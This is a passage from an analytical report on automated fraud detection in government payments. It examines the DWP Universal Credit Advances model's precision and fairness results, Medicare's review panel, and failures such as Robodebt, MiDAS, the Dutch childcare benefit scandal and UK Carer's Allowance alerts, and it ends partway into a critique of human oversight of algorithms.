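An illustrative office makes 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 (1%) are fraudulent and 99,000 are honest. The model flags 80% of the fraudulent payments, or 800, and 5% of the honest ones, or 4,950. Its precision is therefore 800 out of 5,750, or about 14%, which means that roughly six of every seven flagged payments are honest.

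A vendor could truthfully say that this model classifies 95% of payments correctly. But a tool that never flagged anything would get 99% right, so overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here. The same model also performs very differently when the base rate changes:

| Share of payments that are fraudulent | Frauds flagged | Honest payments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
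| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

An office that buys a model tested on a high-fraud scheme, such as an emergency loan programme, should therefore expect much lower precision on routine supplier invoices, even if the model is just as good at telling fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

### Thresholds and staff

Suppose the office's staff can check only 3,000 of the 5,750 flags and choose them at random. They will see about 417 frauds. The remaining 2,750 flags will include about 383 frauds and 2,367 honest payments. The office can either release these payments unchecked and let the frauds through, or hold them until somebody is free to check them and keep the honest payees waiting.

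This is the kind of staff shortage that the National Audit Office found in some UK departments. Departments can respond by hiring more people or by adjusting the threshold to suit the staff they have. Suppose a stricter threshold flags half the frauds and 1% of the honest payments. That produces 1,490 flags, of which 500 are frauds, so precision rises to 34%. Staff can check every flag, so they see 500 frauds instead of 417, even though recall has fallen from 80% to 50%. They also have time for another 1,510 checks, and could use some of them on a random sample of unflagged payments.

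With the original threshold, the office could get at least the same benefit by checking the highest scores first. The case for hiring depends on how much more fraud the additional checks would find. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one adds 4,260 flags, of which only 300, or about 7%, are frauds. The office has to decide whether finding those 300 frauds justifies the salaries and putting 3,960 more honest payees under suspicion.

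Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose the office hires enough people to check all 5,750 flags, and they confirm all 800 frauds but also 10% of the false flags. The office would then refuse 495 honest payees, 38% of all those refused. If it treated every refusal as proof of fraud, it would also overestimate the model's precision, calculating 23% instead of 14%.

### The Universal Credit Advances model

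Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants can ask for an advance, a loan of up to their estimated first payment, to cover bills while they wait for it. Many have little other money, so a mistaken refusal or a slow check can do real harm.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to require a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. After it let people apply online, suspected fraud grew quickly, and by the end of December 2019 staff had identified 97,780 suspected cases. *Advances Model DWP DPIA Part 2*, a DWP data protection assessment, describes how officials estimated the value of these cases at £98 million to £147 million by multiplying the count by assumed average advances of £1,000 and £1,500. Advances averaged only about £570 in 2024–25, so the estimate may have been too high, although fraudsters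 may have asked for more than other applicants.

Since May 2022, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a classifier to screen requests for Universal Credit advances before payment. The classifier refers requests it rates as high risk to an employee, who reviews the available information and decides whether to pay. A refusal doesn't end the Universal Credit claim itself, and the claimant can appeal or ask for another advance.

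Unusually, the employees who review requests don't see the model's score, and nobody tells them that a model sent the case. Their queue also includes randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low risk. A reviewer who saw "94% likely to be fraudulent" might look for reasons to refuse, and this design prevents that. The random cases also let DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses.

Blinding deprives reviewers of any useful clue the model could have given them, such as a bank account that appears on another claim. It may also be incomplete. Employees presumably know that they are checking for fraud, and if most of the cases in their queue are high-risk, they will learn to expect it. Still, blinding is a much stronger safeguard than the usual promise that a human makes the final decision.

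Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment with the same title as DWP's public record, gives results for April 2024 to March 2025. DWP paid 1.4 million advances that year, worth £0.8 billion. It found the model 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraud as random selection, based on comparing the share of the model's referrals that employees refused with the share they refused in a random sample.

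The sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which presumably means that DWP samples the same fraction of each group, so that the mix resembles all requests. If the phrase instead meant half of each, as it sounds, the sample's refusal rate would be at least half the rate among the model's referrals, and the gain could never exceed 2.

A gain of 2.9 is also modest compared with the illustrative office, where the model's precision is about 14 times the base rate. Readers can't calculate the model's precision from the gain, because DWP publishes ratios without the refusal rates behind them and withholds the number of referrals. If employees refused 2% of randomly chosen requests, for instance, they would refuse about 6% of the model's referrals, and the check would have unnecessarily delayed payments to the other 94%.

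### Savings, refusals and delays

Peter Schofield, DWP's permanent secretary (its top civil servant), told MPs in a 2025 letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million over three years. The savings came from about 7,000 requests that employees rejected after a referral. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* gives a similar estimate of £4.4 million since May 2022.

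*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) notes that 7,000 refusals in three years is about 2,300 a year, or less than 0.2% of the number of advances paid. DWP did not tell reporters whether the savings exceeded the cost of building and running the model. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that all of DWP's counter-fraud work saved an estimated £4.5 billion between April 2022 and March 2025. The model would account for about 0.1% of that.

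DWP also argues that the model "contributed to more than halving" the scale of advances fraud. This could be true if fraudsters stopped trying once they knew about the checks. But Schofield acknowledged that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure what proportion of requests are fraudulent. Its estimates were £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25, and these ranges overlap too much to establish a fall between the two years. Schofield credited the larger reduction to DWP's controls as a whole.

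The £5 million may even overstate the direct savings, because it seems to include every refusal as fraud prevented, even any mistaken ones. An honest claimant would have repaid the advance out of later benefit payments, so refusing that person saves the government almost nothing. DWP could check for mistaken refusals by having a second employee review a random sample of refused requests.

DWP typically paid unreferred requests on the same day, while requests that the model referred and an employee approved had a median delay of one day. Other fraud controls caused the same median delay. Up to half of the people whose requests were referred and approved may have waited more than a day, and the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. It also leaves out honest claimants who were refused and had to apply again.

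### Fairness results by group

The fairness assessment compares groups on how often the model referred their requests and how often employees refused the referred requests. A figure of 1 means the group's rate is the same as the comparison group's.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral rate | Refusal rate once referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
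| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure for people aged 66 and over may be unreliable, because they made only 0.1% of the requests analysed. The result for those aged 55 to 65 is better evidence of a problem. The model referred their requests 2.8 times as often as those of people aged 35 to 44, but employees refused a far smaller share of the older group's referred requests. A 60-year-old was therefore at least 2.8 times as likely as a 40-year-old to have a request held up and then approved.

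DWP calls a result "good" when both ratios point in the same direction. Couples and people who reported an illness pass this test, because both of their ratios are below 1. This seems too lenient. If the scores measured risk equally well for everybody, employees should refuse roughly similar shares of the referred requests from each group. They refused couples' referred requests only about a quarter as often as single claimants', which suggests that the model overstates the risk for couples, much as it does for older claimants. (The comparison isn't conclusive, because one group may have more scores far above the threshold than another.)

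By the same reasoning, the result for non-UK nationals is less clear-cut than it appears from the 2.27. Employees refused referred requests from non-UK nationals about as often as those from UK nationals, which could mean that more of the non-UK group's requests were fraudulent. DWP also notes that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so some of these requests may not have come from non-UK nationals.

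But equal refusal rates are reassuring only if employees judge both groups equally well. Suppose the model refers 1,000 requests from each of two groups. In the first, 100 are fraudulent, and employees refuse all of those and 5% of the 900 honest ones, making 145 refusals. In the second, 50 are fraudulent, and employees refuse all of those and 10% of the 950 honest ones, perhaps because foreign documents are harder to verify, which also makes 145. DWP's measure would show no difference between the groups, although the second had half as much fraud and about twice as many wrongful refusals. Hiding the score from employees doesn't prevent this, because they can still see the claimant's details.

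DWP tested only one legally protected characteristic, age. It uses answers to its optional equality questions only if at least 70% of claimants have answered them, and too few of the claimants the model flagged had done so. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP has good reason to distrust answers from a self-selected minority, but it could survey a random sample of referred claimants instead.

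### Three readings of the same results

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination or harm to legitimate claimants. It also acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it.

The National Audit Office was more worried. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* says the office's October 2025 report noted growing concern about fairness and transparency after results showed that the model disproportionately referred older claimants and non-UK nationals. The office also wanted DWP to manage the risk of adverse impacts on claimants as it carried out its new fraud strategy.

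A third body, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), sided with DWP in August 2026. The IMA protects the rights of European citizens who live in the UK under the Brexit agreements. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) concluded that DWP had effective safeguards and that these citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage from the model. Classified information from DWP had satisfied the IMA that the model did not use nationality, or anything similar, as a risk factor.

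The IMA's finding rules out the most direct form of discrimination, but it doesn't explain the 2.27 figure. A model can refer one nationality more often even if it has no data on nationality, for example if it gives weight to a short address history and recent migrants tend to have one. The finding covers only citizens of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, whereas the 2.27 figure applies to all non-UK nationals. Because the evidence is classified, outsiders can't judge how strong it is.

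DWP's view that concerns are minimal seems too confident for claimants aged 55 to 65 and for couples. The published ratios aren't enough to determine whether that view is justified for non-UK nationals. The permanent secretary sent MPs a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness on 10 July 2026, so the 2024–25 results may no longer describe the model in use. The Public Accounts Committee published the assessment in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

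MPs still find it hard to get basic figures. In October 2026 one of them asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristic. The minister replied that DWP did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is presumably consistent with the Advances model, which sends requests to staff who decide on payment rather than to fraud investigators, though the distinction may matter little to a claimant whose advance is late.

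### Review capacity in the wider benefits system

The Advances model is a small part of DWP's checking operation. In Targeted Case Reviews, staff check whether the amounts on existing Universal Credit claims are right. According to Civil Service World's *Fraud and error*, about 6,000 in-house and outsourced staff were doing this work by March 2025. They had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, or about £500 per claim.

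In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that DWP was testing a machine learning model to help choose which claims to review. Researchers at York Law School's Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. If that rate applied to the 1.15 million reviews, about 900,000 would have found nothing wrong. A good model could reduce that number a lot, which would help both claimants and staff. The 21% is not a fraud rate, though, because reviews can also find underpayments, as the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains.

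The Lab argues that DWP's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants, and worries that the new model will do the same. For the Advances model, the published data supports this claim about older and non-UK claimants. People who reported an illness had a much lower referral rate, although reporting an illness isn't the same as being disabled in law.

In October 2026, DWP also began requiring banks to flag accounts that suggest a claimant has undeclared savings or has spent too long abroad. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* says that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing", and announces 2,000 more anti-fraud specialists for jobcentres. It doesn't estimate how many accounts the banks will flag, so it is hard to tell whether DWP will have enough people to review them properly.

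### Medicare's models and panel

Medicare has an even larger gap between the number of payments and of people who can check them. FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now* reports on a talk by Jeneen Iwugo, who leads anti-fraud work at the federal agency that runs Medicare. Her team of roughly 500 is responsible for 4 to 5 million claims a day, or 8,000 to 10,000 for each employee. Its fraud prevention system runs about 250 models a day, and the team uses the results to decide where to look.

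In early 2025, the agency set up what it calls a war room for the highest-risk cases. Lawyers, staff from the inspector general's office and others meet twice a week for three hours and decide immediately which payments to stop. Iwugo said this saved almost $2 billion in less than a year. That is more than $6 million per hour of meetings, so the panel must be reviewing the total billing of large providers rather than individual claims.

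The panel's approach is nearly the opposite of the British one. Its members know they are reviewing the highest-risk cases, and Iwugo described no random cases mixed in. Each case involves large sums, so it makes sense for lawyers and investigators to review it together. They can weigh far more evidence than a benefits employee can in a few minutes. But knowing the risk may make them more likely to assume guilt, and the agency can't learn from these meetings what its models miss.

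Iwugo also said that before 2025 the agency would not act if there was "any legal risk", but that it now weighs that risk against the potential savings. This probably stops both more fraud and more payments to honest doctors. She gave no figure for payments that the panel held and later released. She said the agency had doubled its return on anti-fraud spending to about $14 for every dollar in 2024, which was before both the war room and the more permissive policy.

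### Treasury screening and Do Not Pay

The US Treasury's Do Not Pay service is mostly a matching tool. Federal agencies, and states that run federal programmes, can use it to check a payee against government databases before they make an award or certify a payment, which might show, for example, that the payee has died. Matching doesn't need labels from past investigations, so it avoids the selection problem, but it can only find problems that the databases record. A match can also be wrong, as with the death records described earlier.

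The Treasury's main difficulty has been access to data rather than the quality of its algorithms. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, Treasury official Renata Miskell called the service "underutilized" and said it lacked the authority to use key databases that could verify identity, financial status and death (FedScoop, *Government needs more agency buy-in to fight fraud with tech, officials say*). The Treasury often receives a payee's tax or Social Security number with a payment but can't confirm that the number is genuine.

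### Which savings have an outside check

Medicare's $2 billion and its return of $14 per dollar are the agency's own figures, and Iwugo cited no outside verification. It is unclear how much of the $2 billion the agency has permanently refused to pay and how much it has only delayed. At the hearing, Miskell gave no savings figure for Do Not Pay.

The British figures are somewhat stronger because the National Audit Office has published estimates for the Advances model and for counter-fraud work as a whole, which makes gross exaggeration less likely. But the estimate for the model still depends on whether employees were right to refuse about 7,000 requests, and neither the auditors' summary nor Schofield's letter describes an outside review of those decisions.

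The overall rate of overpayment is a better measure, because DWP estimates it by examining random samples of claims, and the auditors rely on these estimates when they give their opinion on its accounts. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) found that Universal Credit overpayments fell from 9.7% of spending in 2024–25 to 8.5% in 2025–26, and that the part due to fraud fell from 8.0% to 6.8%. Most of the improvement came from a fall in fraud over earnings, such as self-employed people under-declaring their income, so a model that screens only advances can't have contributed much.

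The same report suggests that DWP could save money much more simply, without a fraud score, by checking its own benefit records. DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025–26 because it failed to take account of income from other benefits, even though it held those records. That is about 14 times what the Advances model had saved in roughly three years.

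## How automated errors became wrongful debts and accusations

An honest claimant whom the Advances model flags usually loses about a day. But in the cases below, governments demanded money back, stopped regular payments or recorded people as fraudsters because of software output. Most of the software was very simple. Of the benefit systems, only the Dutch one used machine learning. Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan, and the UK's child benefit checks and Carer's Allowance alerts all applied fixed rules.

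### A wrong rule: Robodebt

Australian law bases many benefits on a person's earnings in each fortnight. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings recipients had reported with the totals employers had given the tax office, which covered a year or a whole period of employment. If a recipient didn't explain a difference, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and treated each share as the recipient's actual income for that fortnight.

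Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, and recipients lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above A$100. These figures are invented, and the real rules are more complicated. A woman works full-time for the first half of the tax year, then leaves her job to study and claims the benefit. She correctly reports no earnings while studying.

| Per fortnight | Real earnings | Benefit paid | Averaged earnings | Benefit the software allows | Supposed overpayment |
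|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnights 1–13, working | A$2,000 | None claimed | A$1,000 | None claimed | None |
| Fortnights 14–26, studying | A$0 | A$500 | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$450 |

Her employer reported A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would lose A$450 of each payment, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. Although she owes nothing, the department could add a 10% recovery fee, which brings the demand to A$6,435.

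Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. Her 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, according to an article on the Austaxpolicy blog by Peter Whiteford, an academic who analysed the benefit data for the later royal commission.

If the employer had recorded the exact dates of the job, averaging would have kept the income in the first 13 fortnights and produced no debt. But correct dates don't prevent errors for people with irregular hours. Under the same invented rules, a casual worker who earns A$1,500 in one fortnight and nothing in the next is entitled to A$500, all of it in the second fortnight. Averaging assigns A$750 to each fortnight, which reduces the calculated entitlement to A$350 and creates a false debt of A$150. Averaging can also favour the recipient. Somebody who earns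 A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$50 of benefit, but would lose nothing if the income were averaged to A$100 a fortnight.

The department applied a rule that assumed steady income to a group in which few people had one. Whiteford found that among recipients who had any income, the share with a stable income over the year was below 3% for youth payments and between 5% and 10% even for parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

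Before Robodebt, data matching identified roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. They could talk to the recipient, examine the file and legally require an employer to supply pay records. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), found that the department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, nearly 40 times the earlier number of investigations. The department expected to save work mainly by no longer asking employers for information and by having recipients enter their own evidence online.

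*Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, shows that officials were warned before the launch. Results from a pilot implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. In January 2017 an employee told a journalist about further errors. The software sometimes counted income twice after misidentifying an employer, and staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence the recipient had already supplied. The department introduced a manual check while publicly dismissing the employee's claims as incorrect. Staff therefore worked on these cases without the power to use evidence that would have shown the debt was wrong.

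### Why outside checks didn't stop Robodebt

Recipients won many appeals, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. But each decision dealt with one person, and the department kept using the rule for everyone else. An office that treats each successful appeal as an isolated correction can repeat the same error hundreds of times without fixing its cause. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the benefits agency set up a system to identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials.

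The ombudsman's 2017 report was the best early chance to stop the scheme. It criticised confusing letters, which at first didn't include the compliance team's phone number, and called for better help for recipients. But Glenn also accepted that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. This is true of almost any calculation, and it overlooks the department's decision to stop collecting the information it needed.

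The report also rejected press claims of a 20% error rate. The department raised no debt in about 20% of cases after contacting the recipient, and the ombudsman noted that this matched the old manual process. The match should have been worrying, because the old process examined only the highest-risk discrepancies. A process that examined nearly all of them should have cleared a much larger share. The 20% also excluded people who owed nothing but never replied, or replied without enough evidence.

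The ombudsman had not seen all the evidence. In late 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had been advised by its own lawyers that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The royal commission found that the department hid that advice from the ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six people referred by the royal commission engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015, and the other intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission published its findings in March 2026 but referred neither person for prosecution, because key admissions were not admissible in criminal proceedings.

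### What Robodebt cost

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered around A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach (2026), who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The average claim was a little over A$4,000. Roughly seven in eight people paid something, so paying can't be treated as an admission that a debt was real. The government could deduct money from current benefits, take tax refunds and collect from bank accounts.

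A first settlement in 2021 provided A$112 million on top of refunds. The royal commission then disclosed thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and two group members tried to appeal against the settlement. In 2025 the government agreed to a new settlement, which provides up to A$475 million more in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The court approved it on 23 June 2026.

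People who lost money to averaged debts can generally choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without providing evidence of harm. Those who paid nothing, or paid no more than their recalculated debt, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Others can submit an individual claim, which can include up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

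About 125,000 people had registered, Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Services Australia expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start individual payments in mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated on 21 October 2026. Some people will therefore have waited more than a decade from the first demand.

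Reported totals vary because some include cancelled debts as well as cash. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* gives about A$2.4 billion, but this includes debts that people had never paid. The refunds and the two compensation sums come to roughly A$1.34 billion. Besides the refunds, which only returned people's own money, the government will have paid up to A$660 million in compensation and costs. Robodebt and other measures in the same budget package were supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

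### A removed reviewer: MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. For nearly two years, the software could issue a fraud finding without any employee reading the case. MiDAS went further than Robodebt, which created debts but didn't usually accuse people of dishonesty.

The process began with a discrepancy, such as a difference between a worker's report and an employer's. Some discrepancies came from a similar averaging error, in which the software spread a worker's quarterly pay across every week of the quarter, including weeks when the person was unemployed. The agency then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the worker had stopped checking after finding a job. If the worker didn't answer within ten days, or chose certain answers, fixed rules produced a fraud finding. The state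 could then demand repayment of the benefits, a penalty of four times that amount, and interest. A supposed overpayment of $2,000 could become a demand for $10,000 before interest.

An unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of intent. The worker may have moved, never seen the message or misunderstood the question.

After claimants sued and state auditors examined the agency, Michigan reviewed its own findings. An early recheck covered 22,427 fraud findings that the software had issued alone, and about 93% were wrong. The completed review in 2017 was larger:

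| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 of nearly 63,000 findings, or 70%, were wrong. The 93% error rate that press reports often quote is correct only for the first batch.

The 44% error rate with human involvement matters most for oversight, because it shows that having an employee take part was not nearly enough to prevent errors. It doesn't show that employees halved the errors, since the two groups probably contained different kinds of cases. An employee who sees only the discrepancy and the missing reply has little reason to reach a different result, and would need to phone the worker or the employer to learn anything new.

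In 2015, Michigan stopped using software alone to issue fraud findings, and it later refunded about $21 million that it should not have taken. In 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. A refund doesn't undo the bankruptcies and lost homes that some claimants also reported.

### A harmful risk indicator: the Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch case is the best-known example of a discriminatory algorithm in public finance, but much of the damage came from a debt recovery rule that didn't involve an algorithm. The two problems should be considered separately, because fixing only one would have left a serious injustice in place.

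Dutch parents receive childcare benefit as an advance and must pay part of the childcare cost themselves. For years, the benefits office held that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't document €200 of her own payments might have to return all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until October 2019. Officials also often labelled parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which stopped them from getting an affordable repayment plan.

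From 2013 the office used a self-learning risk model to score new applications and changes, and the model influenced whom the office examined. It was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and one of its risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory and unlawful, and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million. The UK's Advances model, by contrast, may produce differences between nationalities without using nationality as an input.

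An employee reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores but, according to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, *Xenophobic Machines*, was not told why they had scored highly. Unlike the British employees who review advances without seeing the score, a Dutch reviewer knew that an application had been rated risky but didn't know what to look for. That encourages a search for any missing document, and under the recovery rule, one missing document could be enough to ruin a family.

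Many parents got into trouble without the model selecting them. In one early case, investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it. The total number of victims is therefore a poor measure of the model's error rate, and it would be wrong to describe all of them as victims of an algorithm.

The facts came out only because a persistent lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament pursued them. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. It offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000, and many were still waiting for full compensation. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration. Judges could have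 softened the rule years before they did.

### Wrong or incomplete data

In 2025, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), used border records to look for parents who had moved abroad. Child benefit normally stops if a parent leaves the UK for more than eight weeks. HMRC suspended payments to about 23,500 people whose records showed a departure but no return.

The records didn't cover every return. A family who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin could drive across the open Irish border without creating a UK arrival record. Other parents had booked a flight but never taken it, so they had no return to record. Even a small gap can produce many mistakes. For example, if parents make 10 million trips and the records miss 0.2% of the returns, 20,000 families who came home will look as if they have emigrated.

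HMRC could have caught many of these errors by checking payroll records, since somebody who is on a British employer's payroll every month probably hasn't left the country. It had made this check in a pilot but dropped it when it expanded the exercise. The omission is hard to defend, because HMRC already had the data and the check would have put no burden on the families.

HMRC employees could restore a payment, but only after it had been suspended, and parents had to answer a long list of questions and supply documents to show that they still lived at home. Affected families in Northern Ireland contacted journalists, who identified the Dublin pattern in the autumn of 2025. HMRC apologised, reinstated payments with arrears to parents who were still eligible, and brought back the payroll check. It also said it would give parents a month to respond before stopping their money. The exercise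 ran for only a few months, far less time than Robodebt, largely because parents could easily demonstrate the mistake by showing that they were at home.

Much less is known about the data error behind the New York Medicaid fraud investigation. The Associated Press gave neither the size nor the cause of the mistake that the US administration admitted, so the case is evidence only of a failure to check data before making a public accusation. It's unclear whether anybody reviewed the figures first. New York had advantages that a benefit claimant lacks, including its own data, lawyers and access to reporters. Even so, the correction came after the accusation, and corrections rarely get as much attention as accusations.

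### Alerts that nobody worked through: Carer's Allowance

In the Carer's Allowance case, the automated alerts were often right, and the harm came from not acting on them. The UK pays this benefit to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after somebody with a disability. It was worth about £83 a week in 2025–26. Carers could earn up to £196 a week after certain deductions, but lost the whole payment if they earned £1 more.

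HMRC sends DWP an alert when payroll data suggests that a carer has earned more than the limit. The alert uses a fixed threshold and involves no machine learning. If DWP reads the alert and contacts the carer within four weeks, the overpayment is about £330. If nobody acts for a year, it grows to about £4,300, although the carer may have earned only £52 too much.

For years, DWP checked only half of the alerts. Peter Schofield, its permanent secretary, told MPs in January 2026 that the department had been funded to check 50% and now had money to check them all, according to a transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Work and Pensions Committee* (2026). Staff could now process alerts within days. He pointed out that earnings-related overpayments had already fallen from 2.1% of spending on the benefit in 2020 to 1.3%, so the partial checks did help. But carers whose alerts went unchecked could build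 up large debts while the department held the data it needed to warn them.

This was a capacity problem, like the unreviewed fraud flags in the previous section. When nobody reads a flag, a fraudster benefits, but a carer who has made an honest mistake is harmed because the debt keeps growing and DWP will later ask for all of it.

DWP also misapplied the rules on averaging, often failing to average a carer's earnings when the law allowed it. This was almost the opposite of Australia's Robodebt, which averaged away differences between fortnights that the law required officials to respect. UK law let officials average even irregular earnings if that gave a more accurate picture, but DWP's guidance had not said so since 2015. A carer who earns £250 in one week and £150 in each of the next three averages £175, which is under the limit, but an official who looked only at the first week would say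 that she had been overpaid. A reviewer with the right data would not have fixed this, because the reviewer's instructions were wrong.

An independent review by Liz Sayce, published in late 2025, identified the faulty guidance, which DWP had replaced that September. DWP plans to re-examine about 200,000 cases and expects to find roughly 26,000 people affected. It based this estimate on a sample of just under 1,000 cases, so about 130 of them must have had a different result under the correct guidance. If the sample was random, the true total could plausibly be between about 22,000 and 30,000.

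The remedy covers only people the guidance harmed. One MP put the number of people with a Carer's Allowance debt at 87,000, which would leave around 60,000 who still have to repay. Schofield argued that DWP should correct its own mistakes but must recover money when the overpayment was the claimant's fault. That seems reasonable for a carer who hid a new job, but it's less convincing when DWP received an alert in the first month and didn't open it, because the department's delay then caused most of the debt.

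The committee's chair cited earlier warnings in two reports by her committee, two by the National Audit Office and four by the government's internal auditors. DWP accepted 38 of Sayce's 40 recommendations but rejected an independent audit of its operations. Schofield instead commissioned an internal review of guidance across the department. He said that in spring 2026 a team would start inviting people to apply for reassessment, and that it would finish the work in two years.

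### Reversing the burden of proof

An agency that claims a debt ordinarily has to prove it. In Robodebt and MiDAS, a discrepancy counted as proof unless the person disproved the debt, and the Dutch childcare benefit and British child benefit cases put a similar burden on parents. Carer's Allowance differed because the department often had good evidence of the earnings, but carers still had to notice and report a problem that the department's data already showed.

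This reversal can hide a tool's mistakes from the agency that uses it. Suppose software flags 1,000 people, of whom only 400 owe money. The agency writes to all of them and treats a missing or incomplete answer as confirmation of the debt. If 180 of the 600 innocent people don't reply and another 60 can't find their old payslips, the agency will record 640 debts, more than a third of them false. It will believe that 64% of the flags were right, when only 40% were. Making the letters harder to understand would raise the apparent accuracy further, because fewer innocent people would reply successfully.

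A serious argument for asking claimants for evidence is that they usually know more about their own work and family than the government does, and an agency can't investigate everybody from scratch. Australia's department had asked recipients for pay records long before Robodebt. But a current payslip is much easier to provide when applying than a five-year-old one from an employer that may have closed, and recipients had no reason to keep their old payslips. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, and others noted that the department had also stopped using its legal power to get the records from employers when they described how the onus had shifted to recipients.

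If an agency stops a benefit or takes a tax refund to recover a debt that is still in dispute, the person has to contest it with less money for rent or a lawyer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials should not start or continue recovering a debt while it is under review or in dispute, unless the law expressly authorised it. This would delay some legitimate repayments, but that seems much less harmful than taking money from people who don't owe it.

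City finance offices can reverse the burden of proof on a smaller scale with suppliers. Suppose software flags two invoices for benches as duplicates, and the city deducts A$24,000 from the supplier's next payment unless the firm proves that it delivered both orders. The city has its own orders and delivery receipts, so a clerk should check them before deducting anything.

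## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

State employees in Michigan took part in more than 22,000 of the unemployment agency's fraud findings, and 44% of those were wrong. In the best-known critique of human oversight as a safeguard, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that governments rely on people for a kind of checking that people rarely do well.

### Green's case against oversight policies

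In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals and found three approaches. Some policies restrict fully automated decisions. Others require that officials be free to overrule the machine. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that officials can overrule the machine, understand how it works and weigh other information.

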